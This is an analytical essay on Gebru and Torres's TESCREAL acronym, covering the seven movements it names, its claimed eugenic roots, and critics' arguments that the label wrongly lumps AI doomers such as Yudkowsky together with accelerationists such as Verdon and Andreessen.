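# Is TESCREAL incoherent? Gebru and Torres's "bundle" and its critics

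## What does TESCREAL stand for, and what do Gebru and Torres claim?

TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023 to explain why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human across tasks. They call the seven a "bundle", meaning distinct but overlapping movements with a common history, which they trace to eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children. Many of the people they place in the bundle reject the label. Critics call the bundle incoherent, mainly because it includes both people who want to halt advanced AI and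 people who want to speed it up.

### The seven movements

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the movements appeared.

Transhumanism is the belief that people can and should use technology to become "posthuman", meaning far longer-lived and more intelligent, perhaps with senses that nobody has now. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's online guide to Gebru and Torres's work, dates the start of an organised movement to the late 1980s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose name recurs in this dispute, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

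Extropianism was the first organised version of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 to promote "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy in which intelligence, order and vitality grow without limit. They wanted free markets rather than governments to direct this growth. The institute closed in 2006.

Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", the point at which self-improving AI becomes too advanced for humans to understand. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the Singularity with a 2005 bestseller, in which he predicted it would happen in 2045.

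Cosmism extends the ambition to the whole universe. Sentient AIs and uploaded human minds would leave Earth, build synthetic worlds and eventually re-engineer space and time. Globaia lists only one figure for it, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. The word "modern" distinguishes Goertzel's version from that of the nineteenth-century Russian Cosmists.

Rationalism, with a capital letter, is the outlook of a community that formed around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and has little to do with Descartes. Its members try to reason better by studying probability theory and their own biases. Many concluded that the best use of their reasoning skills was to make sure powerful AI turns out well.

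Effective Altruism is the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, using evidence and explicit calculation. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were central members of the group that formed the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford in 2011. Its first concern was global poverty.

Longtermism grew out of Effective Altruism. Its central claim is that improving the far future matters more than almost anything else, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. The word dates from 2017, but Bostrom had made the underlying calculation years earlier. He estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, an action that raised the odds of such a future by only one part in 10^40 would add 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times Earth's present population.

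### Where the term came from

Gebru is the founder and executive director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*, and made her name with work on algorithmic bias. Torres is a philosopher and intellectual historian of human extinction. In an interview with the writer R.U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first attacking it; their second published paper was a critique. They then spent many years among longtermists. As a former insider, Torres knows the literature and the people better than most critics do. But this is one person's experience, and in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Torres admitted to having been "a bit oblivious"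 to attitudes that they now find throughout the movement.

The collaboration began in late 2022, when Gebru approached Torres about a paper. She told the same audience that she was mainly interested in the eugenics angle of the AGI movement, and that she had not known what cosmism was until she read the first book on AGI. The acronym spared them from repeating long explanations as they drafted. Without the word "TESCREAList", each time they mentioned Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, was close to Goertzel, had run an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had helped to found longtermism.

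Torres claims to have coined the acronym, while DAIR's *TESCREAL* credits both Torres and Gebru. The difference matters because much of the later elaboration is by Torres alone. Torres posted a thread on the acronym in March 2023 and followed it on 15 June with a long Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. The joint paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", came out on 14 April 2024 in the online journal First Monday, in a special issue titled *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*.

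Torres has since written an Oxford encyclopedia entry and a post, online by July 2026, addressed to sceptics of the acronym. The encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, presents the framework as a way to find the root causes of the AGI race, while other critics study the race's consequences, such as worker exploitation or disinformation. Scholars still use the term. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts Gebru and Torres's account of the AI safety movement's origins.

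### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres start with an engineering problem, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI developer Peter Voss defines it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig as a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Engineers can test a translation system because they know what it is for, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can show a system for everything is safe, because it has no defined job to test it against. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they ask why people in the field so often treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

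Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes three kinds of evidence behind Gebru and Torres's historical argument: the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on who funded what, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres use this evidence to distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and worked through breeding. Its supporters encouraged the "fit" to have children and tried to stop the "unfit", in some places by forced sterilisation, and it needed many generations to have any effect. The second relies on genetic engineering and other technologies that could, in theory, alter people within one generation. Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as the link between the two waves and the TESCREAL bundle as the leading example of the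 second.

Gebru and Torres then link the bundle to the AI companies. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with early money from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, an Effective Altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known Effective Altruist donor. Globaia collects these figures from the paper.

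The funding is the easiest part of the case to check. People with ties to these movements funded the early AGI companies, but that alone doesn't establish that they did so because of their beliefs rather than the prospect of a return. Torres concedes in the Truthdig article that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says the framework that "motivates much of this goal" is rooted in the eugenics tradition, and the word "much" allows for commercial motives as well.

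Gebru and Torres then turn to what the race has produced. They regard the promise of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, since both make AGI the most important thing anyone could work on. Jaiswal sets out the harms they blame on it:

- Companies build systems without a defined purpose. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it.
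- The systems consume enormous amounts of energy and data, and the environmental costs fall hardest on marginalised groups.
- Talk of machines that think or feel draws attention away from the companies responsible, including for the treatment of their workers. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI's filters.
- By presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products.

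The paper closes with advice to researchers: stop trying to build an everything-machine and make "well-defined, well-scoped systems" that put people's safety first.

The paper's opening engineering argument and closing advice do not depend on the history in between. A reader could agree that nobody can test a system with no defined purpose and still find the eugenics genealogy far-fetched, or accept the genealogy and still think AGI is worth building. Most of the dispute over the acronym concerns this history, so a critic who refutes it still has to answer the argument about testing.

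### Why these seven, and who counts

Gebru and Torres give four grounds, which Jaiswal lists as shared properties, for treating the movements as one bundle. First, the movements share roots and communities, since all seven connect to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and many people belong to several of them. Second, they share an eschatology, or beliefs about how everything ends, with visions of both paradise and doom. Third, Gebru and Torres find the discriminatory attitudes of first-wave eugenics throughout the community, along with a preoccupation with IQ. Fourth, the movements have influence, chiefly through billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

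Torres had already made most of this argument in a 2023 Truthdig article, based on how each movement grew out of earlier ones, their overlapping membership, their links to eugenics and their shared techno-utopian vision. Torres also said there that members tend to see themselves as literally saving the world, which the paper does not list separately among its four properties.

Some of the four grounds justify grouping the seven movements better than others. The grouping depends on their common roots, their overlap and their shared picture of the future. Wealth and influence explain why outsiders should care about the movements, but plenty of unrelated causes have rich backers. Discriminatory attitudes, even if well documented, are too common elsewhere to distinguish these seven.

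Who counts as a TESCREAList is less settled than the list of movements. Torres defined the term in two ways in the same Truthdig article, first as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. An Effective Altruist who gives to malaria charities, posts on LessWrong and has no wish to see a posthuman would count only under the second definition.

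Even the stricter rule is easier for a transhumanist to meet than for someone who arrives through charity. Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as "just variations of transhumanism", so a committed transhumanist can qualify for four letters of the acronym with almost no further beliefs, while the person who came through charity has to adopt several. Gebru made a similar point in the Truthdig conversation, remarking that the people in the last four letters need not be transhumanists. She suggested that all seven ideologies share the urge to maximise some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism was an influence but replied that one can be a transhumanist, an Effective Altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Torres has since made one belief a requirement, that we ought to create posthumans, while warning that Gebru may read the term differently.

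Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. They claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI. A founder or major funder who turned out to hold none of these views would be a counterexample, but an engineer who has never heard of cosmism is not.

### Three things the label might name

The writer Ozy Brennan opens a critique, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by describing TESCREALism as "a loosely connected group of beliefs". Torres sometimes describes it that way too, calling it a worldview in a Truthdig article. But in the same article they also compare it to "a conurbation of movements", like towns that have grown into one another, and to "a single entity extended across time". These describe three different things: a doctrine, a set of communities and a line of descent.

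People share a doctrine if they agree on something substantial, which one can check by asking them or reading what they write. Communities overlap if the same people keep appearing on the same mailing lists, in the same offices and on the same lists of donors, even if they disagree about a great deal. Descent requires even less agreement, since chemistry came out of alchemy but chemists don't look for the philosopher's stone.

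The malaria donor who does not care about posthumans is evidence against a common doctrine, but may still work alongside transhumanists in a movement they helped to shape. If historians found that Effective Altruism owed everything to moral philosophers writing about poverty and nothing to the Extropians, that would remove one of the historical links between the movements, but people at the two organisations could still share offices and a vision of the future. Two groups with the same ancestors and the same vision might also no longer be in contact.

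## Can one label cover people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down all research aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marc Andreessen wants the same research to go faster, because he thinks delay causes deaths that AI would have prevented. He calls such deaths "a form of murder" in a manifesto quoted in Torres's December 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as "Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", whose supporters call people like Yudkowsky "doomers". He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero".

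Torres places all three men in one movement. Critics find this absurd because the label seems to predict nothing about what the people it covers will do. If all you know about a politician's adviser is that she is a TESCREAList, you can't guess whether she will recommend banning large AI systems or subsidising them. The two camps also don't see themselves as allies. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (Religion News Service, 2026) reports that after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" and Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists.

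### Gebru's "secular religion"

Gebru argues that the hope for AGI and the fear of it come from the same people. In her 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, she described a few clever people who believe they must both build the AGI that saves humanity and guard humanity against an AGI gone wrong. She called this "a secular religion" and said it suits billionaires very well, because they can follow it by putting their intellect and money into saving the species, without giving money to people who are poor now or treating their workers better.

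Her main example was Elon Musk, whom she considers entirely consistent. Whenever someone else controls the leading AGI company, he warns of an apocalypse and then starts or funds a rival. He did so after Google bought DeepMind, and again in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and then announced his own company, xAI. (Gebru said the announcement came the next day. The letter came out in March and the announcement in July.)

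The pattern fits Musk, and it roughly fits the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI because they thought it too careless and then built a competitor. It fits Yudkowsky much less well, because he wants every such company closed, including the ones that worry about safety. But his institute's original mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence", and Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. So there is a good case that Yudkowsky helped start the race. That supports Gebru and Torres's claim about where the race came from, but it doesn't show that he belongs with the accelerationists today.

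### Torres's comparison of Yudkowsky and Verdon

Torres puts more weight on what the two camps ultimately want. In the 2023 conversation, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists imagine the same techno-utopian future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru wondered whether the acronym should include e/acc, and Torres replied that it might have to get "even clunkier". By December, Torres had decided that neither e/acc nor doomers needed a letter, since both were variants of one movement.

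Verdon's unusual argument for this future starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that disorder in the universe will increase until it reaches a maximum. Borrowing from the physicist Jeremy England, he holds that life arose because living things speed this process up by using energy. Intelligent creatures do it better, companies and markets better still, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it best. Verdon concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He thinks AGI is probably the best way to climb it. Torres objects that Verdon has derived what ought to happen from what does happen, and doubts that he has understood England's theory.

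Longtermists want to maximise value, such as the happiness of future people, rather than energy use. Torres argues that the two aims lead to similar outcomes. William MacAskill has written that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Toby Ord has proposed adding a level to the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. Both camps also want the future to contain conscious minds.

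Some of Torres's best evidence comes from the doomers. Someone on Twitter asked whether there was a name for someone who is "e/acc" about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that the existing name was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except human-level AI. Verdon has said that e/acc and Effective Altruism "align on quite a few things".

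In December 2023 Torres still called the differences "not trivial", but compared the quarrel to a family dispute. They have since taken a stronger position, comparing Yudkowsky and Verdon directly. Torres argues that both men want superintelligence as soon as possible, and want it to spread beyond Earth, surround the stars with energy collectors and found a civilisation of many galaxies. The only significant difference Torres now finds is that Yudkowsky first wants to solve alignment, which means making the AI pursue human values, so that people like him survive to enjoy the result. Torres calls the two worldviews "identical twins" and blames the hostility on the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for the way similar groups exaggerate what separates them.

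Freud's phrase may explain why similar people quarrel, but it can't show that they are similar. Torres's earlier article lists a difference that gets less weight in the later comparison. Suppose a conscious AI with wholly alien values killed everyone and then captured the energy of a thousand galaxies. By Verdon's measure that would be a great success, but Yudkowsky would think almost everything worth having had been lost.

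### Is either man a "pro-extinctionist"?

Torres also calls both men "pro-extinctionist". The word fits Verdon better, though not perfectly. An early e/acc website included the line "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", and Torres reports that Verdon has repeatedly said he wouldn't mind if AI replaced us. But Verdon and his colleagues also write about "human flourishing" and about spaceships "so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth". Together, these statements sound more like indifference to whether humans survive than a wish to be rid of them.

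The evidence on Yudkowsky conflicts. He and Soares argue in their book that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want an international ban. In a 2007 essay, "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", he argued that if saving a child's life is good, then so is saving a very old person's, with no age at which death becomes acceptable. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

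Torres cites remarks in which Yudkowsky says he would not mind posthumans replacing humans if they were "better" and suggests that having biological children might be unethical once posthumans exist. On one podcast, Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

Some of this conflict comes from different meanings of "extinction". If everyone alive uploaded their minds to computers, Torres would say that the human species had died out. Brennan thinks an upload with their memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan, so nobody need have died. They accept that Torres may see it differently but object to the "vitriol and condescension" of Torres's arguments. The podcast remark is harder to defend, because sacrificing humanity is not the same as uploading it.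 But Yudkowsky was discussing a hypothetical bargain, and he and Soares argue in the book that present methods would produce nothing like those friendly minds. He also campaigns to stop AI from killing people, so calling him "pro-extinctionist" without explaining all this misleads readers.

### Brennan's essay

Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, published the fullest criticism of the acronym in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, but grants much of Torres's case. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can have their argument only because they share several assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that will decide its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

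Brennan compares using one label for both camps to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about little, but the peasant would notice that both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, to be free to criticise them and to live under the same laws. You would call these shared commitments "liberal democracy". In the same way, the idea of TESCREALism can help an outsider who comes across Yudkowsky or Andreessen knowing nothing about transhumanism. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman uses the acronym this way in Prospect, to explain a debate that otherwise seems esoteric or even insane.

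Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An Effective Altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, much as someone can take part in an American election without believing in every principle behind it. Torres denies ever having claimed that all Effective Altruists are TESCREALists and exempts those who care only about poverty or animals. This exemption doesn't cover the Effective Altruist in Brennan's example, who cares about AI.

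Much of the rest of the essay is about whether these people are dangerous. Torres points to their thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that rationalists and Effective Altruists talk openly about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that it is hard to say where to get off. But Brennan says that the people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon and have not rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

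Brennan also defends longtermism against the charge that it sacrifices the living. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who took only that risk into account would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, so longtermism doesn't imply neglecting the climate. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban, because they think other threats are larger. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is factual, about how likely AI is to kill us and how soon.

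Later in the essay, however, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". The two statements can't both be right. The second supports Torres's case, because if Yudkowsky and Andreessen are divided from their critics by a shared picture of utopia, a name for people who hold that picture is useful.

### When the goal matters and when the policy does

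People can share a distant goal but want opposite things done this year. Torres is a useful comparison with Yudkowsky and Verdon because Torres fears that the AGI race will end in human extinction and also rejects the posthuman future.

| | Stop the race to superintelligence now? | Build it once someone can align it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, according to Torres |
| Verdon | No | Yes, and without waiting |
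| Torres | Yes | No |

For a legislator voting on an AI moratorium, Torres and Yudkowsky are on the same side. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how Torres would enforce it without some threat of military force. The question is fair because Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even at the risk of nuclear war.

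The last column matters for deciding how a moratorium should end. Yudkowsky would presumably want alignment research to continue during the ban and the ban to lift if that research succeeded, whereas Torres would want neither. So the label helps predict whether people would ever want a moratorium lifted, though not how they will vote on one. How useful that is depends on how long alignment takes. If it takes a century, Yudkowsky and Torres will agree in practice for the rest of their lives, while Yudkowsky and Verdon will go on disagreeing about whether anyone should be building advanced AI.

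Alignment hardly seems a small difference, because if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, it determines whether everyone now alive is killed. Torres replies that alignment would not save us. They told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the race, our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Someone who believes that can reasonably think both camps would lead us to the same disaster. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe it, and neither do most people who hope that aligned AI would let them live much longer.

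Torres's ideological map has the same weakness. In the December 2023 Truthdig article, Torres put accelerationism and Effective Altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot map, with AI ethics about three feet away. Those distances mostly measure what kind of future people want. On a map of what people want governments to do about superintelligence this year, Torres would be next to Yudkowsky. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he is affiliated with, even Zuckerman, who accepts the acronym, thinks the struggle between doomers and accelerationists will define how AI develops.

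Torres is one of several people outside the bundle who fear extinction. In the 2023 conversation, Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent researchers, had not belonged to the bundle. She was dismayed that Bengio had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and took this as a sign of a secular religion. But a scientist can come to think AI is dangerous without wanting to colonise the galaxy. Gebru's remark about two sides of one coin applies to people who have both the hope and the fear, as Yudkowsky does, but not to everyone who has the fear.

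Andreessen is a harder case for Torres than Verdon is. He may have been joking when he used the label on Twitter, and his manifesto imagines 50 billion people and the settlement of other planets, which is not obviously a posthuman future. In 2024, Brennan wrote that Andreessen shared Yudkowsky's belief that the future will soon get very strange. In 2026, Brennan wrote that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make us immortal. If Brennan's later description is right, Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about what AI is, as well as how fast to build it.

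## Do the people grouped together share beliefs?

Yudkowsky and Verdon both think about superintelligence spreading across galaxies. Plenty of people in the seven movements have no interest in this, and some are baffled to be told that they do. Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017 and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind it, was asked about the acronym in a December 2024 podcast interview, *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*. He said that in about ten years in the field, "I've never in my life met a Cosmist", and joked that he was apparently in cahoots with these very secretive cosmists to steer the development of AI.

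The New Zealand politics writer Danyl McLauchlan made a related complaint on Radio New Zealand in July 2024. He agreed that some people in these groups want to engineer superhumans. But he said that Effective Altruists generally want to help the poor, and are astounded to be lumped into a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

Torres's answer to Habryka is that few people call themselves cosmists but many think like them. In the post for sceptics of the acronym, Torres argues that Ben Goertzel's cosmism is nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermists give a more explicit moral reason for expanding into space. That reason is total utilitarianism, which holds that a future is better the more total happiness it contains. Habryka certainly knows longtermists, so on this reading he knows people with cosmist beliefs. But if cosmism and longtermism are so similar, the C adds almost nothing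 to a list of beliefs that already includes the L. Brennan instead treats cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism, which is also on the list.

Longtermists also dispute what Torres says they believe. In the 2023 Truthdig conversation, Torres said that even moderate longtermists accept a duty to colonise space and create as many future people as possible. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, argues that transhumanism, space expansion and total utilitarianism are not inherent parts of longtermism, though some longtermists have good reasons to support them.

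The essay is right about the logic. Torres mentions in Truthdig that humanity could in theory last another billion years on Earth. That is long enough for vastly more people to live than are alive now, so someone could put the far future first without wanting anyone to leave the planet. Torres may still be right about the best-known longtermists, several of whom write about settling the galaxy.

### Sennesh and Hughes on "mutually exclusive" tenets

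Eli Sennesh and James Hughes made a more sweeping objection in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", an essay from June 2023 that appeared three days before Torres's long article on the acronym. They argue that Gebru and Torres group together philosophies whose tenets contradict each other, and they call the result a conspiracy theory about a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, and Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published the essay on its blog.

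They also criticise those elites. They want a left-wing futurism, and they worry that condemning all these ideas discourages people from thinking about humanity's future when new technologies make it urgent. They were still disputing the acronym two years later in Bungacast's podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also discussed why anyone should worry about future transhumanism when we have present technologies to deal with.

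One conflict is political. Sennesh and Hughes say that each philosophy has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. Torres describes the core of the bundle as "a libertarian version of transhumanism", which fits the free-market Extropians. A socialist transhumanist who wants the state to give everyone life-extending treatment would disagree with the Extropians about the role of government.

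Torres's post describes other disagreements. It opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party, whose guests Torres modelled on real people. One guest insists that a superintelligence must carry human values into space, while another thinks it should develop its own, even if they are completely alien to us. Some guests want to upload their minds to computers, but one wants to become immortal while staying biological. One says that humans who want to stay as they are should be able to live in peace, but another wouldn't object if AI slaughtered everyone.

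These views can't all be true, but Torres finds that the people who hold them agree on a good deal. They all want someone to build superintelligence, though some would delay it. They all want conscious posthumans to colonise the universe, think the Singularity is close and expect a utopia of abundance and immortality if things go well.

Mutually exclusive tenets don't refute Torres. They show that nobody can consistently hold every view found in the seven movements, but people who disagree about an AI's values can still agree that we should build one. The party example is weak because Torres chose the guests and left out people who give to malaria charities and find the rest of the conversation ridiculous. Every guest wants superintelligence, so their agreement can't show how common that wish is.

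These movements are hard to describe without overgeneralising. An Effective Altruist who recommended Sennesh and Hughes's essay complained that they, too, assumed every longtermist held the most extreme form of longtermism.

"Conspiracy theory" is a poor description of Gebru and Torres's argument, which relies mainly on published writings and reported donations and doesn't require a secret plan. In the 2023 conversation, Gebru said she used one acronym because these people go to the same conferences and take part in each other's movements. Habryka grants nearly as much. He thinks "there's a meaningful thing here" and complains that his own name for it, which strings together rationalism, Effective Altruism, AI safety and existential risk, is an "extreme mouthful". But going to the same conferences doesn't mean that people have the same view of the future.

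### Torres's condition for membership

Torres says critics have misunderstood the claim. Gebru and Torres never said the seven movements were the same, which is why each has its own name. Many Effective Altruists are not longtermists, and Torres wouldn't count some of them as TESCREALists. Effective Altruism is in the acronym mainly because nobody can understand longtermism without it, and because people in Silicon Valley often say "EA" when they mean longtermism.

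According to Torres, a person must have a "posthuman eschatology" to count as a TESCREAList. Torres defines this as the belief that we ought to create one or more new posthuman species, which could be radically altered humans or AI systems that replace us.

In the encyclopedia entry, Torres describes the core of TESCREALism as a philosophy on which advanced technologies "will enable" posthumans to spread through the universe. Someone could accept that prediction and be horrified by it. The later condition includes the word "ought", so a person who expects posthumans but hopes to prevent them is not a TESCREAList.

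Gebru and Torres have also used the word much more loosely, for people they think endorse, or seem to endorse, one or more of the seven ideologies. The table applies this looser rule and Torres's condition to five cases.

| | Endorses at least one of the seven? | Thinks we ought to create posthumans? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruist who gives to malaria charities and has no interest in posthumans | Yes | No |
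| AI safety researcher who rejects transhumanism | Yes, if also a Rationalist, Effective Altruist or longtermist | No |
| Nick Bostrom | Yes | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, once AI is aligned |
| Guillaume Verdon | Only if effective accelerationism is a version of one of the seven | Yes, since AI successors count |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky pass both tests. The malaria donor passes only the looser one and may have nothing in common with Bostrom except an interest in doing good effectively. If "TESCREAList" means anyone who passes the looser test, Habryka and McLauchlan are right that the term lumps together people with very different beliefs.

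Torres's condition excludes the donor and the AI safety researcher. Excluding the researcher answers Brennan's complaint that people can worry about AI without being transhumanists. The condition includes Verdon, even though his movement has no letter in the acronym. So everyone who meets the condition shares a belief, but you can no longer tell who belongs by checking which of the seven movements they have joined.

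Torres writes that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future". If nobody can be a TESCREAList without wanting posthumans, much of that agreement is true by definition rather than something Torres found. To discover whether most Rationalists, or most founders of AI companies, want posthumans, one would have to ask them or read what they have written.

Gebru may not accept the condition. She recalled disliking Effective Altruism when she first heard it described, more than ten years earlier, when the pitch was only to use data to give money efficiently. She found it abstract and remote from the people around you. She sees an urge to maximise some kind of utility in all seven ideologies. That trait fits both the malaria donor and Verdon, but it also fits a health minister who buys whichever vaccines will save the most lives, and nobody thinks that makes the minister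 a TESCREAList.

*Whose Safety?* uses yet another test, describing most proponents of the bundle as sharing the "ultimate fantasy" of a superintelligence more rational than any human. "Most" allows for exceptions, but it is unclear whether the AI safety researcher is an exception inside the bundle or is outside it. Since the paper traces the whole AI safety movement to the bundle, a reader could easily assume she shares the fantasy.

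### The map on the wall

In the post for sceptics, Torres returns to the ideological map to explain how the movements can be distinct and still belong together. Torres now imagines the map as six feet by four, hanging on a wall. Up close, the seven movements are in different places, with a lot of overlap. From across the room, they seem to occupy the same spot, a valley that Torres would label "posthuman eschatology". On this map, Gebru and Torres's own ideology is more than five feet from that valley.

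The grouping works well for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which are similar even when examined closely. It works less well for Rationalism and Effective Altruism, which Torres includes by focusing on their interest in AI. Torres says that Rationalists are "all about" improving the world, above all by making sure that the Singularity goes well. Torres includes Effective Altruism because longtermism is now its biggest cause and AI alignment is one of the main longtermist projects. But Effective Altruism has other causes too, so someone who donates to fight malaria belongs to a movement in the bundle, even though Torres would exempt that donor as an individual.

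Torres also argues that one belief tends to lead to the next. A transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity. Someone who believes in the Singularity probably accepts a future like the one cosmists and longtermists describe, in which digital posthumans colonise the universe. Someone who accepts that future probably thinks we should use superintelligence to bring it about.

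Even if each step is right, the exceptions accumulate. If "probably" means 80 per cent each time, only about half of the transhumanists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) would hold all four beliefs. One reader who commented on Torres's post, for example, thinks that consciousness could survive in uploads, provided they are "quantum" rather than merely digital, but is very sceptical that a Singularity on Earth would lead to the conquest of the cosmos.

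The argument also starts with transhumanists, so it can't establish how many Effective Altruists or Rationalists are transhumanists, which McLauchlan and Brennan dispute.

### How many people want posthumans?

Torres thinks that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Many don't say so, Torres explains, because it seems too obvious to mention, just as Torres has never announced a belief that the Earth is round. Another commenter thought the claim about Silicon Valley must be "super false". The commenter guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, and fewer than 20 per cent of tech employees, were transhumanists by Torres's own definition, which requires wanting to re-engineer humanity into one or more new species.

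Neither of them has counted how many people agree. The comparison with a round Earth also makes Torres's claim hard to test, because it gives a reason to expect people who agree to stay silent, and people who disagree may be silent too.

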